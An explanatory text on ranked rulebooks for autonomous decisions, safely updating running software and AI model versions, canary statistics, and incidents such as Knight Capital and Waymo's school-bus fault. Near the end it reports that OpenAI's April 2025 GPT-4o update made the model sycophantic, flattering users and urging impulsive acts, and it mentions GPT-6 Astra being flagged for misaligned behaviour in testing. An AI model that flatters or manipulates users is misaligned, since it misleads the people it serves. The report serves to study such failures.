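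A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial order, which means that some rules rank above others but some pairs may have no ranking. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if the following holds:

for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-ranked rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*)

In other words, *x* may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. The car chooses an outcome that no other available outcome beats. If all the rules are ranked in a single order, the car keeps the options with the lowest score on the top rule, uses the second rule to choose among those, and so on down the list. No outcome is ruled out in advance, because every available option might break some rule.

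Censi and colleagues deliberately leave some pairs of rules unranked. In one example, a car can pass an obstacle closely by staying in its lane, or leave more room by crossing the lane boundary. If neither lane keeping nor clearance ranks higher, the manufacturer can choose between them. It can also add a ranking later, or a new rule at the bottom, without reversing any preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore fix the most important priorities for a whole country and leave the rest to manufacturers.

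### A changed prediction and the same order

The school bus fault can be written as a small rulebook. Waymo's filing does not describe its software this way, so the scores are invented. In this example, a Waymo car has stopped for a school bus, another car is close behind, and nobody is crossing. The rules, from highest to lowest rank, are to avoid collisions, not to delay priority vehicles, and not to pass an extended stop arm.

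| Action | 1. Impact speed (m/s) | 2. Delay to the bus, old prediction (s) | 2. Delay to the bus, new prediction (s) | 3. Distance driven past the stop arm (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Drive past | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Reverse | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first rule eliminates reversing under either prediction. Under the old prediction, the bus will stay where it is, so waiting causes no delay. The second rule therefore does not distinguish between waiting and driving past, and the third rule selects waiting. Under the new prediction, the bus is about to move and the car is in its way, so the second rule selects driving past and the car does not apply the third rule.

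The order was wrong from the start, but it had no effect while the car predicted no delay. If the stop-arm rule ranked above the delay rule, as it effectively has since the hotfix, the car would wait under both predictions. If the two rules were unranked, the car would wait under the old prediction, but under the new one neither action would rank above the other, so the car could take either. Leaving two rules unranked is therefore safe only if both actions are acceptable.

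The same thing could happen to the refund agent. The shop ranks "hold any payment that looks like fraud" above "refund broken goods on the same day". If a new version of the photograph check flags more pictures as suspiciously similar, honest customers will wait longer for refunds, even though nobody has changed the refund rules.

### Small gains on high-ranking rules

Under strict priority, a trivial gain on a higher-ranking rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. With the order in the table, the car would drive past the stop arm to save the bus one second.

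An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows this effect. A simulated car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. Both are moving slowly towards it, and it can't brake in time. If all collisions rank equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and hits the other vehicle at a lower speed. If collisions that would be the car's fault rank higher, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed. Some lawyers might prefer the second ranking, but passengers probably wouldn't. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, rather than engineers, should set such priorities after a public debate.

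A threshold can remove trivial gains. If the delay rule excludes the first 30 seconds, its score becomes max(0, delay − 30). The predicted delay of 20 seconds then scores zero, and the car waits. But if the predicted delay were 40 seconds, the car would drive past the stop arm again, so a threshold doesn't fix rules ranked in the wrong order.

Treating two scores as equal whenever they differ by less than 30 seconds can make the choice circular. Suppose options A, B and C delay the bus by 0, 20 and 40 seconds, and take the car 10, 5 and 0 metres past the stop arm. B beats A because their delays count as equal and B takes the car less far past the arm. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because it delays the bus 40 seconds less. Subtracting the threshold from each score separately avoids this.

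Even the top rule may need a threshold. If it ranks actions by the predicted probability of hitting somebody, two actions will almost never tie, so the lower rules will hardly ever matter. A car might then never leave its parking space, because every trip adds some risk.

Rules of equal rank can also share a weighted score. Suppose each second of delay adds 1 penalty point and each metre driven past a school bus's stop arm adds 10. Driving 15 metres past the arm would add 150 points, so the car would wait for up to 150 seconds. Weighting allows a large loss to outweigh a small gain, but it also means the car would pass the bus if the wait were any longer, which the law does not allow. Weights better suit rules that a designer is willing to trade against each other, such as those on comfort and punctuality.

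### Conflicts that nobody listed

A more serious difficulty is that no designer can foresee every conflict. In 2019 nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules, which form 105 pairs. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three.

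Arranging the 200 rules in about a dozen groups by priority would automatically settle which rule takes priority in most pairs. If the groups were equally large, about 1,600 pairs would still fall within the same group. Even a complete order could still give the wrong answer in a situation that nobody considered. Waymo's software, for example, effectively resolved the conflict at the school bus the wrong way.

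Designers can search for conflicts by simulation. For each pair of rules, a program looks for situations in which every available action breaks at least one of them, and a person then checks the car's choice. If each pair needed 100 simulations of 10 seconds, 19,900 pairs would take one computer about 230 days, or 1,000 computers less than six hours. People would need much longer to judge the results. The search has to use the new software for predicting other road users, and engineers have to repeat it whenever that software changes.

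Simulations and tests will still miss some conflicts. Waymo validated its hotfix before installing it, and the car park test in Austin used seven real buses. An operator should therefore record every case where a higher rule makes the system break a lower one. A sudden rise in these cases after an update is a warning sign, and in a staged release it can appear while only a few cars have the new version. Waymo found its fault by investigating a similar rise, but by then the release had reached most of the fleet.

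The designer can specify a default action for conflicts that no ranking settles. A car beside a school bus should stay stopped, and the refund agent should hold the payment. In the January case, a stricter default would have kept the car in place until the stop arms folded in or a second person confirmed the answer. But no default suits every situation. During San Francisco's power cut, hundreds of cars stayed stopped and blocked streets, and a warning about a dangerous lamp should not wait for staff.

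The refund agent has only twelve rules, which make 66 pairs, so two people could check them all by hand in an afternoon. They would probably notice that the email limit can block a safety warning. The shop could then let the monitor send one fixed message a day outside the limit, telling the customer to unplug the product and call an emergency number if she is hurt. Because the agent cannot change the wording, a fraudster who pretends to be in danger would get only an extra email.

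## Replacing a model without stopping the service

The shop wants to release that fixed safety message together with a newer version of the rented model. Conversations about refunds can last for days, so shutting the agent down for ten minutes to install both would still change versions partway through some of them. A customer who sends a photograph on Monday and answers a question on Wednesday will deal with both the old and new versions if the shop updates the agent in between, even if nobody is writing at the time.

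The difficult part is the state, which is the information a running system has built up and still needs. For the refund agent, this includes the history of each session, the payments the monitor is holding and the references of unfinished refunds. The new version has to continue from the state the old version produced, so an update can fail even if each version works correctly when it starts from nothing.

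### Quiescence

A component is safe to replace if it is doing no work and nobody will ask it for any. Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The Evolving Philosophers Problem*, called this condition quiescence. They treated a system as a set of components that exchange messages in transactions, where a transaction is a sequence of messages that completes one task. A component is quiescent when four conditions hold:

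- It is not in the middle of a transaction that it started.
- It will not start any new ones.
- It is not working on a transaction that another component started.
- No other component has started, or will start, a transaction that needs it.

This rarely happens by chance. Suppose the shop wants to replace the monitor, which holds every payment for an hour. At 96 refunds in a 12-hour day, it holds eight payments on average. If refunds arrive at random, it is empty only about 0.03% of the time, or 15 seconds a day, and nobody can predict when. Waiting until night doesn't help, because the monitor keeps late claims until morning.

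The operator therefore has to create quiescence. The operator tells every component that might need the monitor not to start new transactions, waits for the open ones to finish, replaces the monitor and lets the other components continue. This would mean that the shop has to stop proposing refunds for an hour.

Shorter transactions can avoid most of this delay. If the monitor writes each held payment into a database, its part of the transaction ends within milliseconds. Releasing the payment an hour later is then a separate transaction, which the new monitor can carry out as long as it can read the old monitor's entries.

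### Tranquillity and version consistency

In 2007 Yves Vandewoude and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, tranquillity, which needs less blocking. The component must still not be in a transaction it started or start a new one. But other components may have open transactions that involve it, as long as it is not processing a request and no neighbouring component is in a transaction in which the component has already taken part and may take part again.

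This suffices because no transaction involves both versions of the component. If the component has finished its part in a transaction, the old version did all its work, and if it has not yet taken part, the new version will do all of it.

The argument assumes that a transaction includes only the requests that its first component makes directly. Any further requests made by the other components count as independent and may use any version. Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues give a counterexample in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*. A web portal gets a security token from a login component and passes it to a processing component, which calls the login component to verify it. After issuing the token, the login component is tranquil because it has finished its work for the portal and has not yet begun any for the processing component. If the operator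 now installs a version with a different encryption method, the new version will reject the old version's token.

The refund agent uses tokens in the same way. Ordinary software issues a token for each case, and the order database checks it later. An update between these two steps could lock the agent out of every open case until that case's token expired and the agent got a new one.

Baresi and colleagues propose version consistency, which requires that a transaction, together with everything it sets off directly or indirectly, never use both the old and the new version of a component. The portal's transaction includes the verification, so the login component must be updated either before it issues the token or after the verification is over. Unlike quiescence, version consistency does not require blocking components just because they might make a request.

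All these conditions are cautious and will sometimes delay a harmless update. Baresi and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every update and every moment, whether the update would work. Their proof uses a system that computes *g*(*g*(2)). The old *g* always returns 0. The new *g* returns 1 for the input 2 and 0 for the input 1, and for any other input it runs an arbitrary program before returning 0. The system returns 0 if it uses either version for both calls. If the update happens between the calls, however, the new *g* receives 0 and runs the arbitrary program. Deciding whether the system will ever answer then requires deciding whether that program will ever stop, which no general method can do for every program.

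They also assume that every transaction ends within a limited time. A conversation with a customer might not.

### Updates at every possible moment

In *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing*, Hayden, Smith and colleagues measured how much the timing of an update matters. They prepared 25 updates between successive real releases of three server programs: OpenSSH for remote login, vsftpd for file transfer and ngIRCd for chat. They then tested each program's normal work, applying the update at a single moment in each test run. They covered every moment just before the program called a function, which is a named piece of code. This gave 14.2 million cases, but they did not have to run most of them because they could prove that those would behave exactly like others.

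One study compared three rules for when a running program can be updated. A rule based on formats allows an update unless old code still running will later use a function or data whose format has changed. A rule based on activity forbids an update while any function the update changes is running. Under the manual rule, a programmer marks the start of each main loop, where the program waits for its next request, and updates can happen only there.

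| Rule | Moments allowed | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14,212,988 | 1,872,485 | 13.2% |
| Formats | 5,131,098 | 49,075 | 0.96% |
| Activity | 2,949,128 | 495 | 0.017% |
| Manual | 11,360 | 0 | 0% |

These totals come from the paper's results for each update. The paper's summary gives higher totals for allowed moments but nearly the same totals for failures.

Following the rule on formats does not prevent every failure, as one vsftpd update shows. In version 1, the function that received an uploaded file also confirmed that the upload had succeeded. Version 2 moved the confirmation to the function that called it. If the update took effect after the old caller had started but before it called the receiving function, the old caller ran with the new receiving function. Neither sent the confirmation, so the customer's program kept waiting for it.

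The activity rule prevents that failure because the caller is still running. However, it would have blocked every update to all three programs, since each update changed the main function, which runs for as long as the program does. The researchers had to split up the programs' functions to make the rule usable, and in OpenSSH the split allowed an update that crashed the server.

The manual rule had no failures, but it was used in only 11,360 cases, far fewer than the activity rule. At the activity rule's failure rate, that many cases would produce about two failures on average, and none about 15% of the time, so the results alone do not prove that the manual rule is safer. A structural reason to prefer the manual rule is that at the start of the loop, the program has finished one request and not begun the next, so a single version handles each request.

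The delay is usually short. Most passes through the loop took under a millisecond, and the longest delay was three seconds, in tests that told the server to sleep. Programs that do several things at once must wait until all their parts have reached a marked point before they can be updated. Hayden, Saur and colleagues measured this wait in six programs under load in *A Study of Dynamic Software Update Quiescence for Multithreaded Programs*. Five needed less than a millisecond and the sixth about 105. The researchers had changed the code to interrupt parts that were waiting for input. With the marked points alone, two of the six programs never got all their parts to a marked point under load. The study measured only the waiting time and applied no real updates.

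The refund agent also has a main loop. It receives a message, runs the model and any tools, answers, and waits. An update between messages can't interrupt an answer. But the agent needs the whole conversation, unlike a file server, which needs little information from earlier requests, so the new version can start at a safe point in the program and still misinterpret what the old version told the customer.

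### Four ways to change a model service

An AI company has to replace weights on many servers at once. Suppose it runs a model on 20 servers, and each server needs ten minutes to load and check a new version.

The company can run two fleets and switch between them:

1. It starts 20 more servers and loads the new version onto them.
2. It sends them test requests, so that slow first runs and missing files don't affect customers.
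3. It tells the router, the program that distributes requests, to send every new request to the new fleet.
4. The old fleet finishes the answers that it is writing.
5. The company keeps the old fleet for a while in case it has to switch back, and then shuts it down.

The switch takes seconds, but the company needs twice the hardware until it shuts down the old fleet. Running both for three hours would use an extra 60 server-hours. Every open conversation also moves to the new version at its next message.

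Replacing servers in turn needs no extra hardware. The company takes two servers at a time out of service, lets them finish their answers, loads the new version, tests it and returns them. Ten rounds of ten minutes take 100 minutes, during which the service has 10% less capacity. The main drawback is that both versions answer customers for most of that time. If the router picks a server at random for each message, a customer who sends four messages when half the servers are new has a 7 in 8 chance of getting answers from both versions.

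The company can prevent this by keeping each session on its starting version. The router stores the version number with the session and sends every later message to a server running that version. This extends version consistency to the whole conversation if the tools and system prompt also stay the same. The company can use this method with two fleets or gradual replacement.

The drawback is that old versions stay in service for a long time. If half of the open conversations end each day, about eight of 1,000 remain after a week, and they still need a server with the old weights. If the old version has a dangerous fault, the customers in those conversations remain exposed to it.

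If only a small part of the model has changed, the company can swap that part alone. In low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, training leaves a large matrix of weights *W* unchanged and learns two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*, which engineers call an adapter. The model then uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter with a width of 16 contains 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

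A server can load an adapter in seconds and keep several in memory. It can use different adapters for different customers at the same time, so old sessions can keep the old adapter without separate servers. But an adapter fits only the weights it was trained for. When the company replaces the underlying model, it has to train new adapters and use one of the other methods.

| Method | Extra hardware | Time to change | Both versions in one conversation? |
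|---|---|---|---|
| Two fleets | 100% during the change | Seconds, after preparation | Yes, once, at the switch |
| Replacement in turn | None, but 10% less capacity | 100 minutes | Yes, possibly back and forth |
| Session keeps its version | Some servers until the last session ends | Days | No |
| Adapter swap | Very little | Seconds | Only if the operator moves the session |

The shop does not decide how the AI company changes its servers, but it can request a fixed version of the model by name and store that name with each session. If the AI company offers only a general name that always points to the latest version, the shop can keep its own prompt and software the same during a conversation, but not the model.

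### Knight Capital's eighth server

Mixed versions are most dangerous when they interpret the same message differently. Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, investigated the loss. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was preparing its order router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The router ran on eight servers and split customers' orders into smaller ones for the market.

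The new code used a flag, a yes-or-no mark on an order, to identify orders for the programme. The same flag had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. The update was supposed to delete Power Peg. Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work.

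The mixed fleet did no harm for several days. When orders with the flag began to arrive on 1 August, seven servers processed them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. That function originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the count to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so the eighth server kept trading after orders were complete. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares, and Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute.

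While trying to find the cause, Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, and orders with the flag now activated it there as well. Returning to the old version did not restore the system's earlier behavior, because the incoming orders had changed.

From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Software could do this check by comparing the hashes of the installed versions on all eight servers and keeping a new function off until they match.

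The refund agent could reuse a mark in the same way. Suppose the old version writes "checked" in a case record after looking at the customer's photograph, and the new version writes "checked" after the warehouse has examined the returned goods. A new copy that reads an old record will refund the customer even if nobody has sent the goods back. The shop should give the new mark a different name, such as "examined by warehouse", and never use the old name again. Each record should also include the version that wrote it, so that a program can reject records it was not built to read.

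### The key-value cache

The methods so far let an answer finish before the weights change. Some systems change the weights partway through an answer, which raises a problem specific to language models.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token it has to take account of all the earlier ones. Every layer of the model that does this turns each earlier token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. If *h* is the layer's input for a token, then

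*k* = *W<sub>K</sub>h* and *v* = *W<sub>V</sub>h*

where *W<sub>K</sub>* and *W<sub>V</sub>* belong to the model's weights. The layer compares the newest token with all the keys to work out how relevant each earlier token is, and then adds up the values in those proportions.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the server stores them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them for every new token. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the cache takes about 57 kilobytes of memory per token, or 570 megabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens.

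When new weights replace *W<sub>K</sub>* and *W<sub>V</sub>*, the cache goes stale. It still contains the keys and values that the old weights produced, and the model would now use these with the new weights. A fresh calculation would give different keys and values, partly because the inputs *h* would also differ after the changes to the layers below. The server can always fix this by discarding the cache and recalculating it from the text, which the update does not affect.

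Two different models may not store the same kind of numbers in their caches. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters that stores a compressed version of the keys and values. This model could not read a cache from Qwen, so a company that moved customers between the two would have to recalculate every cache.

### Changing weights in the middle of an answer

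*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) used in-flight weight updates to speed up reinforcement learning. Usually, all the chips generate answers and then all train the model on them. Chips that finish early have little to do until the longest answer is complete. In PipelineRL, some chips generate answers while others train the model. After each training step, the generating chips pause briefly, receive the new weights over a fast network and continue their half-finished answers. The start of a long answer may therefore come from much older weights than the end.

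A version of Qwen 2.5 7B running on 128 chips learned to solve mathematics problems about twice as fast when its weights were changed in mid-answer as it did with the usual method. The factor of two is approximate because the researchers partly estimated the speed of the usual method from smaller runs. The model learned as well per answer as it did with moderate settings of the usual method, which suggests that changing the weights in mid-answer did not spoil the answers for training.

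They also tested the stale cache directly. They saved the model after every training step and had it write texts of up to 2,048 tokens, moving to the next saved version after the first 128 tokens and then every 64 tokens. They then measured how far the resulting probabilities differed from those of the newest version alone. The measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

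*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log (*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

They did this from three starting points, at the beginning of training and after 100 and 190 steps. In all three, the mixed texts stayed close to those of the newest version. Texts generated entirely by an old version differed more, and the difference grew with the version's age. Keeping the stale cache gave only slightly higher divergence than recalculating it after every change. Piché and colleagues keep it because recalculating would slow down text generation.

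Other training systems choose differently. AReaL, from 2025, discards the cache and recalculates it with the new weights before it continues. In 2026 the open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang have commands for both approaches, which work roughly as follows:

1. The training program announces new weights, and the server stops producing tokens.
2. The server deals with unfinished answers. Depending on the setting, it abandons them, lets them finish first or freezes them where they are.
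3. It copies the new weights over the old ones in the chips' memory.
4. It keeps the cache or clears it. If it clears the cache, it recalculates the keys and values from the text so far.
5. It resumes the frozen answers and accepts new requests.

Engineers developed these in-flight methods for training runs, and the evidence for them comes from training. An operator would need several more things before trusting these methods with customers' conversations.

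Piché and colleagues' test differs from a new release mainly in the size of the change. Successive versions in the test were a single training step apart, and each step made only small adjustments, while a new release may be thousands of steps away from the last one. A slight effect between neighbouring versions therefore doesn't show that a stale cache would be harmless between releases. The effect would have to be measured for each pair of releases.

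Average divergence is also a poor measure of rare, serious errors. For example, a swap could happen while the model is writing the amount in a refund request. If one request in 100,000 came out wrong, the average would hardly change. Such an error matters more in service than in training because a customer receives the bad answer. In training, a bad answer gets a low score and has little effect among many thousands of others. Training can also correct for old tokens by adjusting how much they count, as PipelineRL does.

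The operator would also need a record of which version wrote which part of an answer. Without it, nobody could reconstruct why the agent made a particular payment, or repeat the calculation to look for a fault. Going back to the old version would not remove the new version's entries from the cache, so the server would have to clear the cache anyway.

In-flight updates have almost no advantage for the refund agent. An answer takes seconds, so the server can wait for it to finish before changing the weights. If the server reads 10,000 tokens a second, it needs 0.6 seconds to recalculate the cache for a 6,000-token conversation, and it only has to do this when that customer writes again. The case for in-flight updates is stronger for agents that work for hours, but most of these stop regularly to use a tool, and the server can change the weights then.

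### Two vendors' software in one flight

In February 2026 a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed military aircraft, switched from one company's autonomy software to another's in flight. Anduril builds the YFQ-44A for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. Anduril announced the flight on 26 February. It probably took place on 24 February, the date that Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software* gives for the first flight of Anduril's software on this aircraft.

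The YFQ-44A took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind software became active and carried out a series of test tasks. After it finished, Anduril switched to its own software, Lattice, which repeated the tasks. The aircraft then returned and landed.

Both programs are mission software, which decides how the aircraft carries out its tasks. Separate flight control software keeps the aircraft stable and moves its control surfaces. Engineers had integrated Hivemind with the YFQ-44A's flight control software in many simulations, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). Neither company reports replacing the flight control software during the flight, so it presumably kept running throughout. The shop would do something similar if it replaced the model and left the monitor in place.

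The swap was possible because the Air Force requires a common interface between mission software and aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents the requirement as a way to avoid depending on one vendor. The interface also makes switching easier, because the rest of the aircraft can send the same kinds of messages whichever program is active.

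Anduril's account implies that both programs were on board before take-off. Activating a program already loaded and tested on the ground is much easier than sending new software to an aircraft in flight. The aircraft would have to receive the whole file over a radio link, check its signature, store it and start it for the first time in the air. Neither company claims to have done this. Shield AI said that Hivemind handled "mid-mission updates", but this most likely means changes to the aircraft's tasks.

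The switch also happened at a convenient moment, after Hivemind had finished its tasks and before Lattice started them from the beginning. Lattice may therefore have needed little more than the aircraft's position and condition. This resembles an update at the start of a program's main loop. A switch in the middle of a manoeuvre with other aircraft would be a harder test, because the new program would need a record of what the old one had arranged with them.

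The companies call the change seamless but don't say how long it took or what would have happened if Lattice had failed to start. A sensible design would have the flight control software hold a safe course until one of the mission programs responded. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* adds that the Air Force was not then considering Lattice for the programme's first phase, so the flight also advertised it. The Air Force later selected Lattice for the next phase.

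### A refund conversation that spans an update

On Monday at 16:00, a customer writes that her €80 kettle arrived with a cracked lid. Version 7 of the agent asks for a photograph and tells her that the shop will decide within one working day of receiving it. On Tuesday at 10:00, the shop releases version 8. It has a newer model and a new prompt that also requires a photograph of the packaging. At the same time, the shop lowers the limit for refunds without approval from €100 to €40 because of a wave of fraud. At 15:00, the customer sends her photograph.

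The shop can treat each part of the system differently:

| Part | What happens to an open conversation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt and tool descriptions | It stays on version 7, for at most seven days | One version should finish what it began |
| Refund limit | The new limit applies to the next payment | It protects the shop whatever the agent has said |
| Refund policy | The date of the claim decides | The customer acted under the old policy |
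| Case records and payment references | Both versions read the same database | A change of version must not cause a second payment |

Version 7 therefore proposes a refund of €80 without asking for a photograph of the packaging, which the customer may have thrown away because nobody had told her to keep it. The monitor is the same for both versions and now enforces the €40 limit, so it holds the payment and passes the case to staff. They can see the customer's messages and the promise of a decision within one working day, so they have until 15:00 on Wednesday. The shop owes her the same amount under the lower limit, but the refund now needs staff approval.

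If the fraudsters were exploiting a weakness in version 7 itself, the shop could not leave conversations on it for a week. It would also have to move them if the AI company switched off the old model. In both cases, it should move each conversation between messages, when the agent is not writing an answer or using a tool:

1. The software stops version 7 from taking the next message in that session.
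2. It waits for any tool call to finish, or marks an interrupted refund with its existing reference.
3. It writes a case record from the shop's own data, with the order, the date of the claim, the photographs received, the state of the refund and any deadline that the agent has promised.
4. It starts version 8 with this record and the full text of the conversation, and lets the server calculate a new cache.
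5. It stores the new version number with the session, so that later messages go to version 8.

The record needs to list the promise separately. In OpenAI's chain of command, for example, a model's own earlier messages have no authority, so version 8 might treat "within one working day" as merely something an earlier model wrote. If the shop's software passes on the deadline as the shop's own instruction, version 8 has a reason to keep it. Software can't reliably find every promise in free text, so the shop should have the agent enter each deadline in a fixed field when it makes the promise. Conversations that began before the shop added this field may contain promises that were never entered, so a staff member should read those conversations before the software moves them.

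## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an update

Before the shop moves its customers from version 7 of the refund agent to version 8, it needs evidence that version 8 is at least as good. It can collect this evidence in stages.

| Stage | What the shop does | What it can learn | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Runs version 8 on stored cases | Whether version 8 makes the mistakes that the tests look for | Mistakes that nobody thought to test for |
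| Shadow running | Gives version 8 real messages and discards its answers | How version 8 handles today's requests | How customers respond to version 8 |
| Canary | Lets version 8 serve a small share of customers | Large faults in real use | Small declines and rare harms |
| Wider release | Raises the share in steps to 100% | Smaller declines, and faults that appear under heavy load | Harms that nobody measures |

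The shop can stop at any stage. Once version 8 has served customers, stopping means a rollback to version 7.

### Tests that no customer sees

The shop should test the whole agent offline, not only the new model. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing an update in the configuration that will go into service, including memory, tool rules and workflows.

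A better total score can hide negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1 but got 5.7% of the older model's correct judgements wrong. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.0, the rate was 22.6%. Suppose version 7 of a system handles 800 of 1,000 stored cases correctly and version 8 handles 820. At a rate of 5.7%, version 8 makes about 46 new mistakes and corrects about 66 old ones.

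*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) put 900 test questions to successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each question 50 times because a model may answer differently each time. Even when an update raised the total score, the newer model was reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. On open-weight models, asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a general way to predict which answers will flip and found none, so the shop has to rerun all its stored cases several times each.

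Records of real work make a more realistic test than invented questions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In that simulation, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Shadow running adds current requests and real timing to the testing of an update. In an experiment with robot software, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that shadow running revealed an average of 17 policy violations per run that isolated tests had missed. It also revealed eight cases of unstable retries, a fault that never appeared in the isolated tests.

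Shadow running is less useful for conversations. If version 7 asks a customer for a photograph and version 8 would have asked for her order number, she sends a photograph. From then on, version 8 is responding to a conversation it would not have had, so only its answers up to that point are a fair test. The shop must also block the shadow copy from using the payment tool and only record the refunds it proposes, or customers could be refunded twice.

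The method works better for the monitor and the photograph check, which return one verdict for each input and don't affect what the customer writes next. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a release process of this kind for software that detects attacks on language models. Engineers run the new version in shadow mode and compare how often each version flags harmless text and how many attacks each one catches. The process takes days to weeks.

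### How many sessions a canary needs

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends trying a changed prompt on 5 to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling it back if results get worse. Whether this works depends on how much traffic there is.

Suppose version 7 settles 80% of cases without help from staff, and version 8 settles 77%. The number of sessions needed in each group to detect the difference is approximately

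*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.80 and *p*₂ is 0.77. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that two equally good versions would cause a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test would detect a real fall of this size 80% of the time. The result is about 2,900 sessions in each group.

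If the agent handles 200 conversations a day and the shop splits them equally, the test takes 29 days. A 5% canary gets ten conversations a day. It needs only about 1,600 conversations because the comparison group is much larger, but collecting them still takes more than five months.

A canary of 10% for two days would give the shop 40 sessions. It would have about a 70% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, but only about a 7% chance of detecting the fall to 77%. For a small organisation, a short canary is therefore mainly useful for detecting large failures, but it is still worth running, especially with automatic triggers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests rolling back when policy violations jump, data seems to be leaking or the pattern of tool calls looks abnormal.

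Checking the result every day and stopping as soon as it looks significant makes false alarms more likely. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this with an e-value, a measure of evidence that starts at 1 and rises or falls as results come in. If nothing has changed, the chance that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so staff can check as often as they like.

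The traffic may also change during the test. The shop should compare both versions on the same days, because customers return more unwanted presents in January than in November. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that this is not always enough, because the change in traffic may have corrupted the new version itself. For example, if the shop retrained its photograph check on pictures from a wave of fraud, the check might treat the product most common in that fraud as suspicious long afterwards.

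### Harms too rare to count

Running 30,000 sessions without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, by the same arithmetic as for Waymo's freeway closures. The shop would need all its traffic for 150 days to reach that number. A chat service with ten million sessions a day would need only minutes, but at that failure rate it could still harm 1,000 people a day.

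It takes even more sessions to show that a rare harm has become more common. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, with the same significance and power as before, takes about 235,000 sessions in each group. These figures also hold only if somebody notices every failure. If customers report only one failure in ten, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000 after 30,000 sessions without a report.

The shop should therefore write test cases for rare harms rather than rely on more traffic to find them. Suppose one customer in 2,000 reports an injury, and version 8 mishandles 10% of these reports. A canary with ten sessions a day would produce a mishandled report about once in five and a half years. Fifty invented injury reports in the offline tests would reveal about five mistakes in an afternoon. Test cases cover only harms that somebody has thought of, so the shop also needs the monitor, whose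 limits apply to mistakes that nobody foresaw.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

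The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The update's offline evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares them with everyone else. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

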